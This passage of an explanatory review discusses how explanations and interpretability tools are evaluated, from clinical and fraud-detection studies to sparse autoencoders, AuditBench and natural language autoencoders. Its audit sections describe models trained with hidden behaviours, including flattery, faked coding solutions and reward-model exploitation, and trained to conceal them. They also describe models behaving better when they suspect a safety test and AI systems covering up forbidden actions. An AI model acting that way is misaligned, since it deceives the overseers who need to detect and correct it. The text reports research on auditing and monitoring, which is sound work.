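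Whether the radiologists did better than the AI also depends on the measure. Their ordinary accuracy rose from about 71% to 79%, but the AI alone was right about 90% of the time, so they would have gained more by copying it. Bansal and colleagues found the same weakness in earlier experiments. In balanced accuracy, radiologists with heatmaps slightly outperformed the AI, which scored 82.2%, because they found far more of the lesions. A hospital that cares mostly about missed lesions would have good reason to prefer the radiologists. The factory workers with heatmaps outperformed the AI on both measures.

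Senoner and colleagues chose heatmaps partly because researchers consider them state of the art at localisation across various settings. The paper's main text doesn't report a fidelity or localisation score for the heatmaps that participants saw. The team also generated heatmaps for the X-rays with two other algorithms and found them similar, which suggests the choice of algorithm mattered little. But every participant who got an explanation saw the same type of heatmap, so the experiments can't show whether better-scoring heatmaps would have helped more.

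Explanations may have helped here and not in fraud detection because the factory explanations were easier to check. A worker can compare the spot a heatmap highlights with a picture of a faultless product in a few seconds. The fraud explanations mostly repeated details that were already on the screen. The quality of the AI's advice may also have mattered. The factory AI was right about 97% of the time, whereas the fraud analysts saw only the payments that their model found difficult. An explanation that makes people follow the AI more will do more good when the AI is usually right. These experiments differ in so many ways that either reason could be wrong.

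### Scoring sleep recordings

Kraft and colleagues tested explanations on eight professionals who mark arousals, the brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. An AI suggested where arousals began, either from the start of the work or as a check after the professional's first pass. It gave its suggestions either alone or with explanations, which included feature scores, confidence levels and the threshold it used. Every participant worked under all four combinations.

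Kraft and colleagues' headline result is a gain of about 30% from explanations when the AI's suggestions came as a later check. They measured performance as each professional's F1 score divided by the AI's F1 score on the same recording, so the figure isn't a 30% improvement in the professionals' own results. The F1 score combines the share of real arousals that someone finds with the share of their marks that are correct.

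| When the AI helped | Explanations | Professionals' F1 | AI's F1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a later check | No | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| As a later check | Yes | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| From the start | No | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| From the start | Yes | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

Each condition used a different patient's recording, and the AI did worse on both of the recordings with explanations, so dividing by its score gives a higher ratio for them. If the professionals had scored 0.55 on both recordings in the later check, the ratios would have been 0.73 without explanations and 0.83 with them, an apparent 14% benefit even though the explanations had no effect. The professionals' actual F1 was 13% higher with explanations in the later check and 7% lower when the AI helped from the start. Even these differences could come from the recordings, because one patient's sleep may be harder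 to score than another's.

The right answers were uncertain too, since the experts agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. The figures above treat one clinic's annotations as correct, and the AI was trained on that clinic's data. By this standard, AI help in the later checks raised the professionals' average F1 from 0.42 to 0.56. When they were scored against a consensus of the experts' own unaided work, their average stayed at 0.57. The professionals seem to have learned from the AI to mark arousals as they were marked in its training data, which is useful to a clinic that wants consistent records but isn't evidence of better diagnosis.

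Seven of the eight professionals said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none. Measuring fidelity wasn't among the study's stated objectives. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that their settings may have introduced artefacts into the feature scores, and suggest that unfaithful explanations would be a chance to see whether the professionals noticed them.

### What the pooled results measure

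A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experimental studies that reported over 300 effect sizes. An effect size is the result of a single comparison, and one study can report several.

On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Working together improved results when people alone were better than the AI, but worsened results when the AI alone was better.

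This average doesn't measure the effect of explanations. In the earlier triage example, the nurse alone is right in 70% of cases and the AI in 80%. If the nurse is right in 74% with the AI's ranking and 78% when an explanation is added, the explanation has helped. But both versions count as failures in Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison because they fall short of 80%. In a real example, heatmaps raised the radiologists' ordinary accuracy by about eight points but still left it well below the AI's.

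The meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite is closer to the question because it tested whether explanations improve decisions. It found no significant effect, but an average near zero can include large differences between explanations. If a third of explanations raised accuracy by six points, a third lowered it by six and the rest had no effect, the average would be zero, but the choice of explanation would still matter a great deal.

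Systematic reviews do not always average the results of the studies they collect, but they show some of the reasons those results differ. A 2024 review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which Kraft and colleagues cite, found that clear and clinically relevant explanations often increase clinicians' trust, while ambiguous or overly technical ones may reduce it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes layers of design decisions, which imply that results from one hospital system may not apply to another. Kraft and colleagues also describe research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly.

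### Testing component scores in a meta-analysis

Even a clear average benefit from explanations wouldn't show that better component scores predict better outcomes, because an average doesn't reveal how the benefit changes with the score. Suppose four studies each compare an AI with and without explanations, and the fidelity of the explanations differs between studies. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, under three possibilities.

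| Fidelity of the explanation | Higher fidelity helps | Fidelity makes no difference | Higher fidelity harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A meta-analysis that reported only the average gain would not distinguish between these possibilities. It would also need data on the fidelity of each explanation and a meta-regression to estimate how the gain changes with fidelity across studies.

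A trend across studies could still mislead. If the factory heatmaps had higher fidelity than the fraud explanations, fidelity would appear to predict success, but so would using images, having an accurate AI or employing factory workers. Better evidence comes from studies that randomly assign participants to different explanation methods for the same task. The meta-analysis can then compare the difference in fidelity within each study with the difference in decisions, so that everything the methods share cancels out. Medical researchers require the same trial-level evidence for a surrogate endpoint.

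For such an analysis to be possible, the studies would have to report:

- component scores for the explanations that participants actually saw, on the same cases, rather than scores from another dataset
- how they computed each score, including the masking method, or preferably the model and explanations themselves, so that others can apply one score to every study
- results for people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI but no explanation
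- separate results for right and wrong advice, with the number of cases of each
- the uncertainty of every result, and whether different explanation methods share a control group, since the comparisons are then not independent
- who the participants were and how much time they had.

Researchers would also need to publish disappointing results. If journals mostly accept studies in which a high-scoring method worked, the pooled results will show a connection even if there isn't one.

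The analysis would need about 29 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between differences in fidelity and differences in outcomes. Noise raises that number. With 500 decisions in each condition, as in the second fraud study, a difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. If the true differences between methods typically vary by 3 points, this noise would shrink a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.39, which would take about 49 comparisons to detect.

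Researchers could start with the second fraud study, which tested three real explanation methods and two fake ones on the same model with the same analysts. Those with access to the model could still calculate the fidelity of all five methods. But they would have only five points to compare, and the differences in revenue were too small to distinguish from chance.

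## Tests of interpretability tools on language models

Fraud analysts and radiologists use explanations to make decisions about payments and patients. Researchers who study a language model use them to learn about the model itself, for example whether it has a hidden flaw or has detected a harmful request. The outcome is then whether the user completes the task, and researchers can often check the answer because they planted the flaw or labelled the requests themselves. The user may also be an AI agent, a language model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own. An agent can repeat the same investigation from scratch hundreds of times, so researchers can compare far more tools than they could with three fraud analysts.

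### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into long lists of numbers called activations. Many researchers have thought that the individual numbers mean little because the model mixes several concepts in each one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of second network that Guo and colleagues used to check a model's training data for toxic comments, is meant to separate these concepts. It rewrites each list as a sum of a few features, and researchers hope that each feature will stand for one concept, such as French cities.

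Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic design. An encoder turns the activation *x* into a longer list *h*, which says how strongly each feature is active. A decoder then uses *h* to build a copy of the activation, *x̂*:

*h* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d *h* + *b*_d

The network learns the values of *W* and *b* during training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which allows most features to be off at any moment. Training looks for the values that minimise

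‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the active features' strengths, weighted by λ.

Suppose an activation is the pair (4, 3), and three features point in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The first two together reproduce the pair exactly with strengths of 4 and 3, for a total of 7. The third alone also reproduces it exactly, with a strength of 5. The second term is smaller for a total of 5 than for 7, so the network learns to use the third feature instead of the first two.

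The network learns its features without labels. After training, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it.

### The scores and their blind spots

Developers mostly judge SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity. Sparsity, written *L*₀, is the average number of features active at once. One way to measure reconstruction is to put the copy back into the language model in place of the original activation and see how much worse the model predicts the next word:

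loss recovered = (*H*\* − *H*₀) ÷ (*H*_orig − *H*₀)

Here *H*_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, *H*\* is its loss with the copy, and *H*₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the score is 0.95. Despite this high score, the extra 0.4 of loss means, with the usual natural logarithms, that the model typically gives the right word only two-thirds of its original probability.

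A third score measures how well a feature's label predicts its activity. A language model reads the label and guesses which new passages will activate the feature. Researchers usually average the results over randomly chosen features, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider misleading because the average ignores how often each feature is active. For example, out of 1,000 features, 990 might score 0.9 and each be active on one word in a thousand, while the other ten score 0.5 and are each active on every second word. The plain average is about 0.90, but the average weighted by activity is 0.57, because about five of the six features active on a typical word have poor labels.

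A useless SAE can also score well. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could give every possible activation its own feature. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one feature active at a time, but researchers would learn nothing from it about how the model represents information.

Real SAEs have a milder version of this problem, called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so separate features for "pig" and "mammal" would both be active on the word "pig". The SAE can activate one fewer feature by building the mammal part into the pig feature and leaving the mammal feature off for pigs. This improves sparsity and need not worsen reconstruction, but anyone who relies on the "mammal" feature will miss the pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that might work on 95% of them and fail on an arbitrary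 5%. Such gaps could matter a great deal in a feature meant to flag dangerous requests.

### Do better scores carry over?

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, mainly on the small language model Gemma-2-2B, and compared them on eight measures. Some of these are the standard scores, and others are closer to practical uses. In one, a classifier meant to identify people's professions had also learned to rely on gender. The researchers switched off about 20 gender-related features and checked whether the classifier identified professions more accurately. In another, they tried to remove the model's knowledge of hazardous biology without harming its other knowledge.

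Designs that improved on the standard scores did not reliably improve on the other measures. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best designs at the same sparsity, but it did best on five of the eight measures. Designs of this kind led by 30 to 40% on absorption and on removing the gender bias. Of two other designs, one was better at reconstruction and the other at avoiding absorption.

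Size had a similar effect. As the number of features rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction and the label scores generally improved, but absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Most designs also got worse at removing the gender bias, probably because a larger SAE splits broad concepts into narrow ones, so 20 features cover less of "gender" than they do in a smaller SAE. A developer who chose the largest SAE for its reconstruction score would often have chosen a worse tool for removing the bias.

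These results are good evidence against ranking SAEs by reconstruction alone, at least on Gemma-2-2B. In a much smaller model, Matryoshka's advantage at removing bias disappeared, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to that model having learned the concepts less well. The biology measure uses only one test set, because Gemma-2-2B lacked the knowledge needed to test it on the others. The researchers still regard reconstruction and sparsity as necessary, and they advise against merging the eight measures into one score because any weights would be arbitrary.

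SAEBench's eight measures also fall short of testing a complete task, since none of them involves using an SAE to find out anything new. The benchmark mostly ranks SAEs against each other, but on several of its tasks, simpler methods beat all the SAEs.

### Comparisons with simple baselines

The obvious alternative to using features is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. Researchers train it on labelled examples of whatever they want to detect. It takes little compute, and the basic idea is decades old.

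Smith and colleagues compared the two on detecting harmful requests. They reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with ambitious goals, such as catching a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible. They also chose a test they thought would favour SAEs. A probe that uses every number in the activation can learn accidental patterns in its training data, so one that uses only a few meaningful features should, in theory, work better on unfamiliar requests.

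The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the test set of unfamiliar requests had 3,850. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are texts designed to bypass a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The test set used different sources, different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

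| Probe | Familiar requests | Unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE feature | Couldn't fit even the training data | Much worse |
| About 20 SAE features | Good | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

They also found that a linear probe trained on the SAE's copies of the activations did significantly worse on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the SAE had lost information about harmful intent. A good reconstruction score can't rule this out. If harmful intent accounts for 1% of the variation in the activations, an SAE could lose all of it and still reproduce the other 99%.

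SAEs did help in one way. Their features showed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as ending in brackets. Smith and colleagues removed these clues before running the comparison, since the linear probes might otherwise have relied on them. But they think they could have found the problem by other means, given more time.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). SAE probes sometimes won on a single dataset, but almost any reasonable method will do that if it is tested on enough datasets. The team therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a collection of ordinary methods improved the collection's performance, and found that it didn't do so consistently. They also found that simple methods did about as well as SAEs at spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data, two uses where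 SAEs had looked promising.

Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority because of their own result and other teams' negative results on probing, steering models and removing knowledge. They wrote that their own result alone would not have changed their plans. They did not call SAEs useless, and an SAE might still be valuable when nobody knows what is wrong with a model, as in an audit. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find what somebody has already thought to look for.

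### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours to detect, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible coding problems. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour, using two methods, one of which worked better.

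The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It audited every model 16 times with each tool.

Some tools, including SAEs and steering, need access to the target's activations. Steering changes these activations, for instance to make the target more honest. Other tools only change how the auditor prompts the target. With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message, and with text completion, it continues a text outside the chat format. The researchers also made assisted versions of these three tools, in which another model writes many varied inputs and the auditor gets all the results.

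| What the agent had besides chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Each figure for a single tool comes from 896 audits, so luck in individual runs has little effect, though a different set of 14 behaviours could change the tools' ranking. SAEs provided little benefit for any type of target. The five tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% on the easiest targets, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on targets with the stronger training against confession.

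SAEs made a large difference in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone. With SAEs, it succeeded in eight, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with either assisted text completion or assisted prefilling, so SAEs were helpful but not necessary.

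### Why good tools didn't help the agent

While building the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues scored them as components with a quick check on 12 of the models, which judged whether a tool's output was informative about the model's true behaviour. Tools that did well in such standalone tests often failed to improve the audits, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three explanations.

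Agents often don't use a tool, or use it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill the target's answer, they often started it with words the target would probably have chosen anyway. The assisted versions worked better partly because the agent no longer had to make these choices. They also produced many more samples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better tool use from the effect of more evidence.

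A noisy tool can also distract the agent using it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised.

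The last explanation is that recognising evidence of a known behaviour is easier than working out an unknown behaviour from the evidence. On the model that fakes coding solutions, SAEs found a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Anyone who knows the hidden behaviour can see the connection, but the agent didn't know it and asked general questions about puzzles and code.

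This seems the most important of the three for component scores, because the quick check uses the answer, which the auditor doesn't have. A better check might give the tool's output to a model that hasn't been told the behaviour and ask it for ten guesses. This would still miss distraction, since the model would have no other task, but it would no longer reward clues that make sense only in hindsight.

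The gap may depend on the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest current model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of assistance may matter less as agents improve. They also ran their SAE tool on only 50 general prompts, which might never trigger a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. Researchers planted all the behaviours by brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops by itself, so every tool could have a lower success rate on such flaws.

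### A tool that did help

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports better results with a different tool. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary text instead of a list of features. One language model writes the description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what thoughts an activation contains, so the developers count a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

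The component score is the share of variation in the activations that the rebuilt versions reproduce. It rose from 0.3–0.4 after initial training on summaries to 0.6–0.8 at the end. Over the same period, the descriptions improved on five tests of whether they contained information the researchers knew should be there. Some gains were small. On one test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

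Reconstruction was therefore a fair guide to progress within each training run but less useful for comparing NLAs across models. The Opus 4.6 NLA always had the lowest reconstruction score of the three NLAs but did best on four of the five tests. Differences between the underlying models make this hard to interpret.

As the reconstruction score rose during training, the descriptions kept making false claims about the text at a substantial, roughly constant rate, and the writing got steadily worse. In early experiments without the initial training on summaries, some NLAs produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores kept rising, so two networks can evidently exchange information in a form that readers can't use.

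The researchers then gave NLAs to an auditing agent. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the target had learned that its odd behaviors matched documented biases.

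Agents with NLAs could do this without searching the target's training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen with earlier tools. A typical successful agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then found this described as a known reward-model bias in the NLA output. SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting the habits.

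NLAs did not help in every condition. When the agent could search only the early training data, it found the incriminating documents almost immediately, and the researchers say NLAs were almost a distraction. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. The researchers had changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This seems reasonable, since the old rule undervalued such evidence, but it could also favour NLAs. The test involved only one target, so it shows that a tool can close the gap, but not how often this happens.

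NLAs also helped diagnose a flaw that nobody had planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. The NLA descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it answered. In one case, this began before the prompt's only obvious clue, the word "vodka". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and they searched for such examples and found them. A linear probe could hardly have helped in this way, because nobody would have known to train one to detect that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker.

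Other uses are harder to check. A model that suspects it is in a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. NLAs suggested such suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those the model never mentioned it. There is no independent record of what a model suspects, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. For instance, it generally fell or stayed the same when they made the tests more realistic. This supports using the measure to compare tests but not to estimate how often a model is suspicious.

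### Understanding before there is a task

Comparisons on fixed tasks may undervalue tools meant for problems nobody has identified yet. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early statement by Elhage and colleagues, who hoped that reverse-engineering models would help to explain known safety problems, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate those of models that do not exist yet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the broader argument that without knowing how models work, people are less able to judge whether AI systems are sentient and may deserve rights, and no benchmark of audits would measure whether a tool helps with that judgment.

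*takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a summary of Kantamneni and colleagues' project, accepts that a more ambitious vision of SAEs may be worth pursuing, but distinguishes this from believing that current SAEs are great. It argues that without measurable improvement on a useful task, it is unclear whether research towards that vision is making progress. As a compromise, Smith and colleagues did not require SAEs to beat the linear probe in their test. They would have been encouraged by a method that came close while working differently.

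That seems a fair standard for a tool at an early stage. A tool that has had years of investment should help with something, even if not every basic discovery immediately improves an audit. Researchers can also build on the language-switching case to test how well tools find unknown problems, by recording the hypotheses a tool suggests before looking at the training data and then counting how many prove right. One success is encouraging, but without a count of the failures, researchers can't tell how far to trust the next suggestion.

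### Where the matter stands in late 2026

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team said that over the previous year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards directly solving problems that matter for making advanced AI go well.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team's main aim used to be to understand fully how models work by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

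Part of the reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text is proving workable. But much of Lindsey's case is that such translations are needed. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

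In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks tangle concepts together. If so, researchers can study a network's own neurons without an SAE. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were interpretable in an early image model, but 99 to 100% were after later improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. According to testingthewaters, a companion post reports that automatic descriptions of neurons in language models predict when the neurons are active. SAEs also did well on component scores like these, so the neurons still need a test like AuditBench.

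Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" for reading activations that more reliably picks out the intermediate steps a model uses in its reasoning. Identifying these steps is closer to what an investigator wants than a reconstruction score, but it leaves open whether an investigator would do better with the lens.

Anthropic already bases some of the monitors for its deployed models on tools that turn activations into text. The tools can therefore be judged by whether the monitors catch bad actions and how much time people lose to false alarms. Lindsey's team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

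## When understanding covers only part of a system or some situations

Interpretability tools explain only some of what happens inside a language model, and most explanations of simpler systems are incomplete too. People who rely on them need to know what is missing. Understanding can be partial in three ways:

- It may cover only some parts of a system. Suppose one program fills in missing blood pressures and another ranks the patients. Nurses could have a perfect explanation of the ranking and no idea that half of the blood pressures are guesses.
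- It may cover only some situations. An explanation method that works for adults might fail for children.
- It may not go very deep. A nurse may know what the system recommended but not why, or know why and still be unable to predict the next ranking.

Coverage describes parts and situations. Depth is a separate matter, since a plain list of every ranking would cover every patient and explain nothing.

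### Three levels of depth

In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) divide depth into three levels adapted from research on situation awareness (how well pilots and other operators understand what is happening around them).

| Level | What the user knows | A question for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What the AI did or is doing | Which patient did the model rank first? |
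| Comprehension | Why it did that, and what this means for its goals | Which measurement put patient A above patient B? |
| Projection | What it will do next, or would do in other circumstances | If patient B's oxygen fell by four points, who would be first? |

To test these levels, evaluators first list the user's goals, the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision requires. They then run a simulation of the task, freeze it at random moments and ask questions like the ones in the table. They can mark the answers right or wrong by comparing them with the actual state of the simulation. Stumpf and colleagues suggest using this technique to check whether explanations have given people an accurate picture of an AI.

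Scoring each level separately is useful because people can do well on one and badly on another, as they did with different kinds of question in Waterschoot and Tintarev's restaurant study.

How deeply a user needs to understand a system depends on the task. Stumpf and colleagues compare a driver, who only has to know how to operate a car, with a mechanic, who has to know how it works. An auditor who wants to know how the model will treat future patients needs projection, but a nurse checking whether the model used an outdated record may not.

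### The same fidelity score with different limits

Gaps in coverage do more harm in some cases than in others. Suppose the triage model makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and its explanations are faithful in 950 cases, so fidelity is 95%. Suppose also that an idealized user corrects every error that comes with a faithful explanation, misses every other error, and never overrules a correct recommendation.

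| | Failures spread evenly | All failures fall on the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity over all 1,000 cases | 95% | 95% |
| Fidelity when the AI is right | 95% | 100% |
| Fidelity when the AI is wrong | 95% | 50% |
| Errors the user can catch | 95 | 50 |
| Best reachable accuracy | 99.5% | 95% |

The AI alone is right 90% of the time, so explanations could raise accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points in one case and at most 5 in the other. The hospital could not tell from the overall fidelity score which case it was in.

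The explanation method's failures and the AI's mistakes may well have a common cause. For example, a patient unlike anyone in the training data could lead to errors in both the model's prediction and its explanation. Explanation failures could then be concentrated in the cases the AI gets wrong, rather than spread roughly evenly across all cases.

Evaluators can check this by measuring fidelity separately on recommendations they know are wrong. A random sample of 200 recommendations would include only about 20 errors, which is too few. If the true fidelity on errors were 50%, the estimate's margin of error would be about 22 percentage points with 20 errors and about 10 points with 100.

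Averages hide large differences between cases in language models. Researchers often look for a circuit, the components of a model that are crucial for a particular task. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, a circuit found with the leading method can look faithful on average while its fidelity varies widely between examples. The circuit also changes when researchers rephrase the prompts or even draw a new batch from the same source.

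### Explanations that fail on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often study a network by simplifying it, for instance by keeping only the few strongest patterns in its activations. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified model that behaves like the original on familiar inputs also does so on new ones.

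They trained small language models on strings of brackets such as ([]){}, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. It does this through attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier parts of a text.

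The researchers then reduced the numbers that control this attention to a few dimensions. With only four, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on strings with familiar structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably. The simplified model seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost the finer detail that the original needed for unfamiliar structures.

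Another simplification made the model attend only to the highest-scoring bracket. This version matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better. Someone who studied only the simplified model would therefore have overestimated how well the original handles deeper nesting. A simplified model that matches the original on one kind of unfamiliar input isn't guaranteed to match it on another.

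Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. Simplified and original versions agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not noticeably less on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Simplifying one component, which seems to copy earlier words, cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

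All of these models were small by current standards, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger gaps.

Using unfamiliar examples to choose what to keep might narrow the gaps, but a method that keeps the strongest patterns can still drop something important. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With only the two strongest patterns in its activations, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard feature. Anyone who interpreted the two-pattern version would have concluded that the network hadn't learned the hard feature.

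### People facing unfamiliar cases

People might also be able to contribute most on unfamiliar cases, because the AI makes more mistakes there. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this on three tasks in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or what someone's profession was from a short biography.

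The researchers created unfamiliar cases by leaving defendants in their early twenties or younger out of the training data for the two crime tasks, and short biographies out of the data for the third. Each task had 1,296 participants, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table shows how often people and the AI were right when working separately.

| Task | People, familiar | AI, familiar | People, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
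|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with the AI's help did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, they came closer to the AI's performance and sometimes slightly exceeded it in the crime tasks, but never significantly. Much of the narrowing was due to the AI getting worse. In the release task, the AI's accuracy fell by 13 points from familiar to unfamiliar cases, while unaided people's accuracy fell by 5.

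In the same task, participants agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often when the cases were unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people may be better at recognising the AI's mistakes in those cases. But the same difference appeared among participants who never saw the AI's predictions and whose answers only happened to match them. So the result doesn't show that anyone used an explanation to notice that a case was unfamiliar.

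Poor fidelity probably doesn't explain the disappointing results, because the AI was a simple linear model and the explanations came straight from its weights, for familiar and unfamiliar cases alike. But the explanations didn't show when a case fell outside the data the model had learned from. For example, a user could see exactly how the model weighed a 19-year-old's previous arrests without finding out that it had learned those weights from older people.

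Some participants got interactive explanations, which let them change details such as a defendant's age or number of arrests and see whether the prediction changed. This should help with projection. But interactive explanations didn't improve accuracy or make people accept fewer wrong predictions than fixed ones did. In the crime tasks, more participants found the AI's help useful when the explanations were interactive. Participants who got interactive explanations of reoffending predictions were also more likely to name race and sex among the features that most influenced their decisions. Liu and colleagues worry that interaction may reinforce people's biases, although race was also one of the three strongest predictors in that dataset.

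### How much of a language model researchers can explain

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model takes between a prompt and its answer. To make one, researchers replace part of the model with features that people can try to interpret, similar to those in a sparse autoencoder, and trace how the active features affect each other.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using a replacement model with 30 million features. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph linked Dallas to Texas, and linked Texas and "capital" to Austin. To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

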